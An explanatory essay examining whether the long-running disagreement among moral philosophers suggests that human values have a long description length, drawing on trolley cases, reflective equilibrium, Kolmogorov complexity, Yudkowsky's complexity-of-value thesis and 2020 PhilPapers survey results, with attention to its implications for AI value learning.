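# Persistent moral disagreement as evidence about the complexity of human values

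## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Moral philosophers study what makes acts right and outcomes good. They have done so for well over two thousand years, since Plato and Aristotle in Greece and Confucius and Mencius in China, and they still disagree about the basic principles. Nonconvergence is the failure of inquirers to move towards agreement on a question over a long period, and ethics looks like a clear example. If able people have searched for moral principles for so long and still disagree, does that suggest that the principles are complicated?

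Philosophers have more often used moral disagreement to argue against the existence of moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces the argument back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that people call the same thing good and bad and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. In the twentieth century, John Mackie argued from the variety of moral codes that there are no moral facts. We can ask how complex human values are without deciding whether moral facts exist. Human values here are what people care about for its own sake, and the question is how much anyone would have to write down to specify them. Complexity of value is the thesis that the full specification is long and does not reduce to a few simple rules.

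### Why it matters for value learning

The question matters in practice to people who build AI systems. In value learning, a machine infers what people value from their behaviour, choices or statements, so that programmers do not have to write those values out by hand, which is harder than it looks. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells from the human body. This instruction omits most of what the people giving it care about, including whether the patients agreed to the experiments. The machine would do what its programmers wrote, which may differ from what they meant.

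Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do, assuming that they act effectively to get it. Often the aim is only to imitate the person. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a larger aim, which is to learn a utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) that captures what humans care about, so that a machine pursuing it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Such a machine will meet situations that nobody has judged for it, and it has to extend what it has learned to cover them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem, and argues that human values have a rational structure that lets a learner infer some values from others. It also argues that the common practice of representing values by simple utility functions has hidden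 this structure.

How a learner should generalise from its examples depends on what it is learning. If a short principle captures what people value, a learner can reasonably favour short principles, and a philosopher might even find the right one and give it to the programmers. If no short principle does, a learner that favours them may settle early on a simple rule that fits its examples but fails in other cases.

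When people disagree about values, a learner also needs to know whose values to learn. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) points out that discussions of AI alignment tend to assume some way of resolving disputes about values, and offer little guidance when human experts remain divided. One response is to estimate separate value systems for different groups within a society instead of looking for a single answer. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for doing this. Whether this is the right response depends partly on why the groups differ.

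### Moral theories and case verdicts

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or outcomes good. A case verdict is a judgment about what ought to be done in one described situation. Most moral theories in current philosophy belong to one of three families:

- Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences.
- Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects would be, because they break a moral rule or duty.
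- Virtue ethicists start from good character, and explain other moral ideas through traits such as honesty and courage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) illustrates the difference with the example of someone who obviously ought to be helped. A utilitarian, who is one kind of consequentialist, will point out that helping maximizes well-being. A deontologist will point to a rule, such as treating others as you would want them to treat you. A virtue ethicist will say that helping would be charitable or benevolent. All three reach the same verdict for different reasons, so people can disagree about theory while agreeing about what to do. No family of theories ignores what the others emphasize. A consequentialist, for instance, can value honesty as a trait that tends to produce good results.

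Each family also contains many theories. Classic utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick defended, is the usual example of a simple one. It holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks it down into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. A philosopher can keep the focus on consequences but deny that pleasure is the only good, or count the average per person instead of the total. The encyclopedia's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) separates deontologists who care most about what an agent intends from those who care most about what the agent causes. On the most familiar deontological views, a person may not commit certain wrongs even to prevent other people from committing more wrongs of the same kind.

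### The switch, the footbridge and the experience machine

Philosophers test theories against imagined cases, a few of which have become standard. The trolley cases began with Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a runaway tram can only choose which of two narrow tracks it takes. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot assumed we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared this with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. This would also sacrifice one person to save five, but the idea appals most people. Foot remarked that we have strong intuitions about such cases, but that it is not easy to see the principles involved.

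She suggested that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would injure one person to help others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, changed one detail. In what is now known as the switch case, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one workman instead of five. Thomson thought that the passer-by may throw the switch. But throwing it kills a man, while doing nothing only lets five people die, so throwing it should be wrong if killing one is worse than letting five die.

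In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley before it reaches the five is to push him into its path. Again, one person would die and five would live. Thomson reported that everyone she asked in conversation said it would be wrong to push him; surveys came later.

Thomson used a further variant to test whether the difference is that pushing the man uses him as a means, while the death of the workman on the side track is not needed to save the five. In this variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the workman, who is heavy enough to halt it. The passer-by therefore needs him there, yet Thomson still thought it permissible to throw the switch. She proposed instead that a person may redirect an existing threat from many people to fewer, provided that the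 means of doing so do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights, whereas turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's. She admitted that it was not clear to her why there should be exactly this exemption. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, she later decided that she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution. The article argues that this change of mind was a mistake and that no solution is uncontroversial.

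These cases also illustrate the danger for a value learner. A machine trained only on verdicts about the switch might reasonably infer that one should always save the greater number, and it would then push the man off the footbridge.

The third case concerns what makes a life good. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks whether you would plug into a machine for life if it could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not know that you were in the tank. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

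Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in, and offered some reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that human beings did not make. Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. If readers are right to refuse, hedonism is false. Some hedonists reply that pleasure includes being pleased that something is so, as when a mother is pleased that her daughter got good grades. They say this pleasure exists only if the daughter really did get them, so a machine could not supply it. Nozick returned to the example in 1989 and asked readers who would plug in to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse, before they changed their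 minds because they thought that only experiences can matter.

### Reflective equilibrium

That remark raises the general question of whether the principle or the verdict should give way when the two conflict. The most widely used answer in moral philosophy comes from John Rawls. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person begins with considered judgments, those made while well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The person then looks for principles that would explain these judgments and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgment clash, the person may revise either. Someone who believes in minimizing deaths but recoils from pushing the man off the footbridge can qualify the principle, or can keep it and accept that pushing him is right, which philosophers call biting the bullet. A person reaches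 reflective equilibrium after adjusting their principles and case verdicts until they fit together.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person tidies up the judgments they started with and changes little. In the wide form, which Rawls favoured, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background knowledge from fields such as psychology and economics. In principle, they would consider every plausible alternative, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

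Because reflection can change a person's mind, "human values" can mean either what people care about now, going by their present judgments, or what they would endorse after reflection. One of these could be simple and the other complicated. A person with a complicated set of present judgments might discard most of them on reflection, or might keep most of them.

### Weighing evidence

To ask whether disagreement is evidence of complexity is to ask how far it should change our confidence. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. It starts from a prior, the probability that a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. In the form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the two multiply:

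new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose it rains in a town on 20 nights out of 100. After a rainy night the street is wet in the morning nine times out of ten. After a dry night it is wet three times out of ten, because the street-cleaning lorry has been through. A resident sees a wet street one morning. The prior odds of rain were 1 to 4. A wet street is three times as probable after rain as after a dry night, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. Counting gives the same answer. Of every 100 mornings, 18 are wet after rain and 24 are wet after a dry night, and 18 out of 42 is about 43 per cent.

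So the wet street is evidence of rain, but rain is still the less likely explanation. The result also depends on how often the lorry comes. If the street were wet after nine dry nights in ten, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the resident should still put the chance of rain at 20 per cent, even though rain nearly always wets the street.

The evidence from moral disagreement is that moral views have not converged. Its strength depends on how much more probable this nonconvergence is if human values are complex than if they are simple. Nobody has a record of a hundred civilizations from which to count how often moral views converge, so any figures put into Bayes' rule are judgments. The conclusion also depends on the prior, which is the probability given to each hypothesis before considering the evidence. A simplicity prior favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

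### Four explanations

Four explanations of the disagreement need comparing. The first is that human values are complex, so each short theory captures only part of them. The second is motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth. They may resist a sound moral view, for example, because it condemns something they want to do. The third is that people's circumstances differ. Polygamy is accepted in some societies and not in others, and people in both might be applying the same basic principles to different conditions. The fourth is underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits several incompatible theories equally well. If the verdicts people share are too few or too ambiguous to single out one theory, careful and honest inquirers could go on defending different ones.

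More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Two people arguing about the death penalty may disagree about whether it deters murder, one of them may have a career that depends on the answer, and both may be drawing on values that no short rule captures.

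## What it means to say that human values are complex

Writers on AI who call human values complex usually mean that those values have a large description length, a term from computer science. An object's description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This is more exact than the everyday sense of "complex", which can mean long, intricate or just hard to understand. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov introduced this definition in the 1960s to measure how much information a single object contains.

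### Description length

Let x be a string of symbols, U a programming language and |p| the length of a program p. Then:

K_U(x) = the length |p| of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

Suppose x is "01" repeated a million times. It has two million characters, but a very short program can print it. Writing the number of repetitions in binary takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program stays the same however large the number is. If x instead records two million tosses of a coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than x can print it, because the record has no pattern to exploit.

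The answer depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol prints the whole of *Hamlet*, and *Hamlet* would then have a description length of a few bits. The invariance theorem, which *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits to Kolmogorov in 1965, limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x:

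|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

This holds because a programmer can write an interpreter for B in A. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program makes it an A program, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x. (An interpreter for the *Hamlet* language would have to contain the text of *Hamlet*.) The constant can still be large, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that this has an important effect on short strings. A 50,000-bit interpreter adds little to a billion-bit description, but it could far outweigh one of only 1,000 bits. Saying that human values take 8,000 bits therefore means little without naming the language, and it is more meaningful to say that their description is far longer than the interpreter for any ordinary language.

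No program can compute the description length of every string. Finding a short program for an object shows that the object is simple. A long search that finds none may be some evidence that the object is complex, but it does not prove it.

To apply the measure to values, let V be a rule that takes a full description of any outcome and returns a score for how good it is. K(V) is the length of the shortest program that computes this rule. V can stand for people's present judgments or for what they would endorse after reflection.

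### Values given a model of the world

Much of any description of human values refers to things in the world. A rule against cruelty to children requires some account of what a child is, but a machine that already has information about children may need little of that account. Conditional description length measures how much description is still needed. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) defines K(x|y) as the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as auxiliary information.

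If W is a model of the world, then:

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V|W) + a small term

To see why, take the shortest program that produces W and the shortest program that turns W into V. Running one after the other produces V, so the shortest program for V cannot be longer than these two together, plus a little code to join them. Information about the world can lengthen the shortest description of V by at most another small constant, since a program can ignore the information. Both results follow from the properties of description length that Marcus Hutter lists in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

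Suppose that W takes a billion bits, and that V takes a million bits from scratch but only a thousand once W is available. The model of the world then contains 999,000 bits of information about values. The bound above is very loose here, because most of W describes details, such as the positions of rocks, that have little to do with what people care about. According to *Two heads are better than two tapes*, each of two strings is almost equally helpful in describing the other. Someone who read a full specification of human values would therefore learn nearly 999,000 bits about the world, including that it contains children, music and meals.

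If K(V) is small, K(V|W) must be small too, but K(V|W) can be small even when K(V) is large. Values could take a million bits to write out from nothing and still be easy to specify to a machine that understands people well. K(V) is the relevant measure for a programmer who starts with an empty file, while K(V|W) is closer to how much a value learner with a good model of the world still has to learn.

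### Yudkowsky's thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has done the most to spread the idea that human values are complex in this sense. The fullest statement of his version is *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. The article considers an AI that cannot consult people after it is built, so its programmers must specify its goals completely in advance. Its thesis is that these goals would have to contain a lot of information, and that an AI with simple goals would not do acceptably good things.

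The thesis presupposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If intelligence brought good values with it, nobody would need to encode them. But orthogonality alone does not make encoding them hard, since good values might still be as easy to encode as the paperclip goal. Three further propositions are supposed to rule this out: intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility.

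Intrinsic complexity means that human values consist of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. Yudkowsky's main illustration is an eighteen-entry list, from Frankena's *Ethics* (1973), of things that people have thought good for their own sake. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure and happiness, as well as truth, knowledge, beauty and the experience of art. Some entries concern other people, such as love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, and a good reputation. Others include virtue, harmony in one's own life, achievement, self-expression, freedom, security and adventure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) calls it one of the most comprehensive lists suggested. Almost any philosopher's answer to what is good for its own sake appears on it in some form, though it does not explicitly mention wilderness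 or animal species.

Freedom often makes people happier, but people may also want it for its own sake. If they do, it belongs on the list of human values separately from happiness. Arbital imagines a powerful agent that cares only about happiness. If this agent could make a large number of brains and set them all to maximum happiness, it would have no use for free people. Someone who objects to that outcome cares about something besides happiness.

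Even one item on the list may take a lot of explaining. In an Arbital thought experiment, programmers try to tell an AI what worthwhile happiness is. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmers explain that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmers' answers contains something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

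Frankena himself thought that the experience of the things on the list is good, rather than the things themselves, because it is satisfying or also involves some kind of excellence. That reduces most of the list to two factors, satisfaction and excellence. But he also said that the standards of excellence differ for athletics, art, science and morality, and that kinds of satisfaction such as contentment and bliss cannot be measured on one scale. A program would have to include all those standards, so a theory with only two factors could still have a long description.

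Incompressibility is the claim that no clever principle will greatly shorten a specification of human values. Arbital's standard example of a failed attempt to find such a principle is Bentham's reduction of everything to pleasure. A more recent example is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that all human value comes down to finding better ways to compress sensory information.

Fragility is the claim that a small error in specifying human values can lose most of the value. An AI given 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve nothing worthwhile, rather than 95 per cent of what was possible. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition, which might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind might settle for the feeling of discovery or friendship without the real thing, as in Nozick's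 experience machine. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoyed them. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares specifying human values to dialling a phone number. Getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to someone who is 90 per cent similar to your friend. Fragility and complexity are different properties, however. A ten-digit number is fragile but simple, since it takes only about 33 bits to specify. A large photograph takes millions of bits, but most people would not notice a few wrong pixels. A flawed goal can also do more damage when the optimizer is powerful, because it may find an extreme outcome that the goal fails to exclude, while a weaker optimizer might never find it.

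Arbital concludes that no simple goal written by hand would secure an adequate share of the possible value. This conclusion depends on both properties, because even if K(V) is large, a short rule might agree with V in nearly every case that matters.

Yudkowsky contrasts values with the search for truth, which he thinks has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection favoured humans who could find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later let humans discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that does well on a varied set of moral problems may still fail on the next one.

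### The counting argument

Arbital's reason for expecting incompressibility in advance is that most strings are incompressible. Consider all possible files of 1,000 bytes. A byte is eight bits, so each file has 8,000 bits, and there are 2^8000 of them. We want to know how many have a description of at most 990 bytes, which is 7,920 bits. Each program produces at most one file, so there cannot be more such files than there are programs of up to that length. The number of programs is at most:

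1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^7920 = 2^7921 − 1

Dividing by the number of files gives:

share of compressible files < 2^7921 / 2^8000 = 1 / 2^79

That is about one file in 600 billion trillion. For descriptions of ten bytes or less, the share is below 1 in 2^7919. Arbital gives the share for 990 bytes as less than 1 in 1,024, which is true but much too weak, because that is roughly the share for saving ten bits, and ten bytes are 80 bits. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives the general rule that at least half of all strings of a given length have no description more than one bit shorter than themselves, at least three-quarters have none more than two bits shorter, and so on.

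The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to a file picked at random, with every file equally likely. The first 1,000 bytes of π in binary look random, yet a short program computes them. English prose also compresses well. Most of the files on anyone's computer come from processes that leave patterns, so the count is no reason to expect a compression program to fail on them.

If human values came about by something like a long series of coin tosses, the counting argument for their complexity would be nearly decisive. But a hedonist thinks that the great variety of human wants comes from one source, and so will not accept that every 1,000-byte specification was equally likely to begin with. We therefore need some account of where human values came from before we can use the argument. The argument also assumes from the start that the specification is 1,000 bytes long, a number that Yudkowsky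 chose for illustration. Arbital acknowledges that there is no central demonstration that all simple proposals must fail.

### Other claims that sound similar

Saying that human values are complex is different from saying that people have many basic values, a claim philosophers have debated for much longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. E. Moore thought it absurd that a world containing only pleasure could be better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty. He could be right that there are many basic values even if human values are not complex. If each of Frankena's eighteen items had a short definition and a ten-bit weight, the weights would add only 180 bits to the description. If a description of human values has to be long, most of its length must come from the definitions and from how the items interact. A person with only one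 basic value could also have complex values, if that value were something like worthwhile happiness.

Complex values need not produce a complex future. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more: a wish, much stronger than all the others, to fill the universe with matter that feels constant pleasure. As long as the alien can't fulfill that wish, it behaves much like a typical human. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes very uniform. Dai thought that something similar might be true of people. A galaxy's resources may easily satisfy most human desires, and the few that can never be fully satisfied would then determine how the remaining resources are used. An AI with only those few desires might achieve nearly everything people want if values add up, but not if they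 multiply, so that losing one makes the others worthless.

Going the other way, a future can look complicated although the goal behind it is simple. The rules of Go are short, and programs that try to win at it are elaborate. If S is a finite set of possible outcomes, a program can score each outcome with V and pick the best, so:

K(best outcome) ≤ K(S) + K(V) + a constant

A civilization spread over many galaxies could therefore have a short description in the technical sense, however intricate it looked.

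The shortest program that specifies human values might take longer to run than the universe has existed, because description length ignores running time. In an extreme case that Arbital discusses, there might be a tiny program that picks out human values by simulating whole histories of evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turns out much like humanity. Nobody could run it, and it would be monstrous to try. Arbital therefore restricts its thesis to feasible and acceptable methods of building AI. The thesis differs slightly from the claim that K(V), the length of the shortest program, is large, because a tiny program like this would refute that claim.

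An instruction can also be short because it tells the machine to get the answer from people. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed one such instruction, which is roughly to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. It is short because it leaves the information in people, just as "print the book on my desk" is short however long the book is. Arbital excludes such instructions by saying that there is no simple "non-meta" solution, meaning one that states the goal itself rather than a way to find it. In the notation used above, such an instruction would make K(V|W) small and leave K(V) large. But someone would still have to turn it into a program, and Arbital says that no one knows a simple rule for inferring people's true values from observations of them.

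Finally, people might have different values without any of them having complex ones. Suppose everybody cared about exactly one of eight simple things. A program that contained the eight definitions would need only three more bits to specify any one person's values. If the differences followed no pattern, a record of eight billion people's values would take about 24 billion bits. These people would disagree a lot about morality, though each person's values would be very simple. Another population might share the same enormously complicated values and agree about everything. Frankena's view falls between these. He thought that everyone might find all the items on the list good to some extent, but that some people's best lives have more security and other people's more adventure.

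### The evolutionary argument

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* offers an account of where human values came from. Natural selection favours genes only for how many copies of themselves they leave, including copies in relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Yet evolution produced people who care about other things. People who cared only about fitness would eat because they knew that food was necessary for reproduction, and they would lose interest in sex as soon as they used contraception.

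Such creatures are possible in principle, but the essay explains why evolution did not produce them. No animal could have understood inclusive fitness, which biologists worked out only recently, or foreseen that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter and have young the next year. So selection produced brains that rewarded animals for things they could notice at the time and that usually led to reproduction. Sweet food tasted good, and animals came to want sex, status and allies, and to be curious about certain kinds of problem.

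When human ancestors later became able to plan, they used this ability to get more of what they already wanted. This was a much smaller evolutionary change than replacing all their desires with a single desire for fitness. The old desires persisted even where they no longer served reproduction, so people use condoms, eat chocolate and listen to Bach. In Yudkowsky's phrase, a single goal had splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". The LessWrong Wiki concludes that there is no reason to expect these desires to reduce to any one thing, or to each other.

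This argument is better evidence than the count of strings, because it describes an actual process and explains facts that a single basic desire would not. It is good reason to think that people's present motives are varied and somewhat arbitrary. For example, people get bored without a steady supply of novelty, while many other possible agents would explore for a while and then repeat the best thing they had found. The argument does not establish how many bits it would take to describe these motives, since a thousand desires might have a lot in common. It also concerns only the motives people have now, some of which they might not endorse.

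### Whether the complexity would survive reflection

In 2011 Dai accepted that most apparent human values are complex. But if someone's actual values are those they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, he saw no particular reason to think these must be complex too. Many apparent values might be mere behaviour, which people would discard after enough thought.

Dai took boredom as an example. He certainly had the emotion, and sometimes wished he got bored less easily. When he asked why a future without boredom would be bad, he found he disliked things that were too easy. When he asked why that mattered, the only reason he could think of was that he wanted to show other people he liked a challenge, which did not seem a good basis for a preference. In his view, a person needs a reason to turn an emotion into a value, but no special reason to leave it out.

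According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we have less reason to trust a moral belief if evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was true. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that these arguments support drastic revisions to human values, which an AI that reasons about values might carry out. So the evolutionary history that suggests our present values are complex may also be a reason to give some of them up. The simple values might not survive either, since evolution explains why people like pleasure at least as well as it explains why they get bored, and a thorough sceptic might discard both.

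Dai's critics doubted that people would give up so much. Few of those who say they favour simple values would agree to lose their sympathy for others, or to let an outside agent control their lives too closely. Some values also tend to make people resist losing them. Parents who love their children, for example, will not willingly reason their way out of that love. But false beliefs can also make people resist losing them, and that is no reason to keep them. Reflection might treat such values and beliefs alike, and its outcome may depend on its starting point.

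Another reply is that anyone who claims human values are simple needs strong evidence. Few of the values an agent could have are simple, and an agent would probably have to be built around a simple one to end up with it. Human brains show no sign of such a design. They contain a great deal of accidental detail, which is very unlikely to reduce to a simple summary.

But not all of a brain's complexity concerns values. Some people with Tourette's syndrome swear involuntarily, and the brain also determines exactly how easily each person becomes addicted to gambling. Nobody would include these in a specification of what people care about for its own sake. Once we leave out some of the detail, we need a further argument that much of what remains belongs in V, including for people who would reject it on reflection. Simplicity also isn't rare everywhere, since much of mathematics is simple in the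 relevant sense.

The comparison with air is weaker for reflective values than for present ones, because people who seek reflective equilibrium look for principles that unify their judgments, while air molecules have no similar tendency to form a grid. This search makes a simple result more likely than it would be by chance, though people also give up principles that conflict too badly with what they care about. The case for complexity is much less secure for reflective values than for present values, where it would be fairly strong even if nobody disagreed about ethics. The LessWrong Wiki acknowledges that the values relevant to morality might be a manageable subset of all the things people want.

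### Unsettled choices in utilitarianism

Suppose someone does reflect and becomes a utilitarian, wanting only the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. This rule is short to state, but a computer program could not apply it without a test for whether a physical system feels pleasure, and how much. If a machine stores its reward as a number, does it feel ten times as much pleasure when the number is ten times larger? If two computers run exactly the same happy mind, is that one happy life or two? If someone gradually removed the memory and intelligence of a sophisticated AI that seems to matter morally, the program would have to calculate how much the AI mattered at each stage. It would also need a way to compare infinite worlds, where the totals may not be defined. Changing one of these answers can completely change which future the program ranks best.

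Choosing between two clear options takes one bit, so twenty such choices would add only 20 bits to the program. Most of the length would come from stating the options precisely, especially from defining pleasure. The same problem arises outside ethics. A programmer who wanted an AI to maximize paperclips would have to decide whether staples count as paperclips, and whether clips too small to hold any paper do.

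Dai replied that this makes all values complex, and does not show that human values are much more complex than those of a pleasure-maximizing machine. The difference affects what a person should do. Someone who expects to end up as a utilitarian might reasonably try to settle the remaining questions and write the answer into a machine. For someone whose values, after reflection, still included most of Frankena's list, settling those questions would be a small part of the work.

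## How far moral philosophers disagree, and about what

Moral philosophers seem no closer to agreement today than they were in the time of Socrates, as Sampson remarks in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*. Recent surveys give good evidence about whether philosophers disagree now, but there is much less data on whether their views have moved closer together over the centuries. It also matters whether they disagree about moral theories or about what to do in particular cases.

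### Measuring convergence

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Why Isn’t There More Progress in Philosophy?*, measures convergence on an answer by how much agreement on it grows between two dates. To find out how far a field has converged on a question, he looks at the answer that is most popular at the later date. One measure of agreement he suggests is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often people actually disagree, and D_e is how often they would disagree by chance. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

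Suppose ten philosophers answer two yes-or-no questions. Six say yes to the first and six say no to the second. A century later, nine of their ten successors say yes to the first and nine say no to the second. The chance rate of disagreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the twenty pooled at each date differ. It is 53 per cent at both dates.

- At the start, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of philosophers disagree on each question, or 53 per cent, so α ≈ 0.
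- At the end, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20 per cent, so α = 1 − 0.20/0.53 ≈ 0.62.

The group has therefore converged by about 0.6. One drawback of the measure is that alpha can be low even when most people agree. If nine out of ten had said yes to both questions, alpha would be slightly below zero, because two answers drawn at random from such a one-sided pool would seldom differ anyway. Chalmers leaves open which measure is best.

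He calls convergence large if it matches what the hard sciences have achieved on their big questions over the same period. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900, while philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. A proper test would need surveys of philosophers from 1809 and 1909, which do not exist.

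Disagreement at any one time is weak evidence that a field isn't converging, because people stop counting a question among the big ones once everyone agrees on the answer. A field that settled every question within fifty years could still look badly divided in any given year.

### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the fullest evidence of philosophers' current views in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. In October and November 2020 they invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take an online survey, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Everyone received 40 main questions and a random ten of 60 additional ones, and could answer the rest if they wished. Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, and could endorse several answers to the same question, so the percentages can total more than 100.

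More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and about 80 per cent placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy in English-speaking universities. The survey included no questions from non-Western traditions, so we can learn little from it about, for example, modern followers of Confucius. Men were also more likely than women to respond. Correcting for gender and field of specialization changes the figures below by about three percentage points at most, but Bourget and Chalmers could not correct for differences they had no data on.

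PhilPapers' *Survey Results* include a question on normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right. Of the respondents, 37.0 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32.1 per cent deontology and 30.6 per cent consequentialism. Only 25.0, 19.7 and 21.4 per cent respectively endorsed one of these views exclusively. The other third answered differently, and about 15 per cent of all respondents endorsed a combination. *Are We climbing the same mountain?* describes the field as largely a war between three parties. It asks whether a view that drew on all three, as some philosophers' views evidently already do, would be more likely to produce agreement.

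The table below compares this result with others from the survey. The third column gives the probability that two randomly chosen respondents picked the same answer, counting only people who picked exactly one of those listed. A question with three answers tends to look more divisive than one with two, so the last column gives what this probability would be if the answers were equally popular.

| Question | Accept or lean towards (%) | Two respondents agree (%) | If evenly split (%) |
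|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37.0, deontology 32.1, consequentialism 30.6 | 34 | 33 |
| Moral principles | Generalism 54.6, particularism 33.7 | 53 | 50 |
| Well-being | Objective list 53.2, desire satisfaction 18.6, hedonism 12.7 | 50 | 33 |
| Switch | Switch 63.4, don't switch 13.3 | 72 | 50 |
| Footbridge | Don't push 56.0, push 22.0 | 60 | 50 |
| Experience machine | Refuse 76.9, enter 13.3 | 75 | 50 |
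| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible 81.7, impermissible 13.1 | 76 | 50 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1, permissible 17.7 | 69 | 50 |
| Eating animals | Meat permissible 48.0, only other animal products permissible 26.5, neither permissible 18.4 | 40 | 33 |

Philosophers agree on normative ethics barely more than they would if consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics were equally popular. They are also divided between generalists, who think that morality rests on general principles, and particularists, who deny this. If the third of respondents who lean towards particularism are right, the search for the correct short principle was bound to fail.

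There is more agreement about well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. Just over half of respondents favour an objective list, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Only about one in eight favours hedonism, the simplest of the three views. But philosophers who favour an objective list may disagree about what is on it. Frankena's eighteen items and a list containing only knowledge and friendship would both count as objective lists.

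Philosophers agree more on most of the practical questions. The main exception is eating animals, where 44.9 per cent think it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances and 48.0 per cent do not. No question in the table divides respondents more evenly, and this one concerns something most people do every day. The trolley figures also overstate agreement, because the third column excludes the nearly a quarter of respondents who gave some other answer on each of the two cases.

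### How firm the verdicts are

Philosophers who favour consequentialism tend to be more willing to push the man off the footbridge. The correlation is 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so a philosopher's theory is a useful but far from reliable guide to their verdict. It is unclear from this correlation whether people push because they are consequentialists or became consequentialists because pushing seemed right to them.

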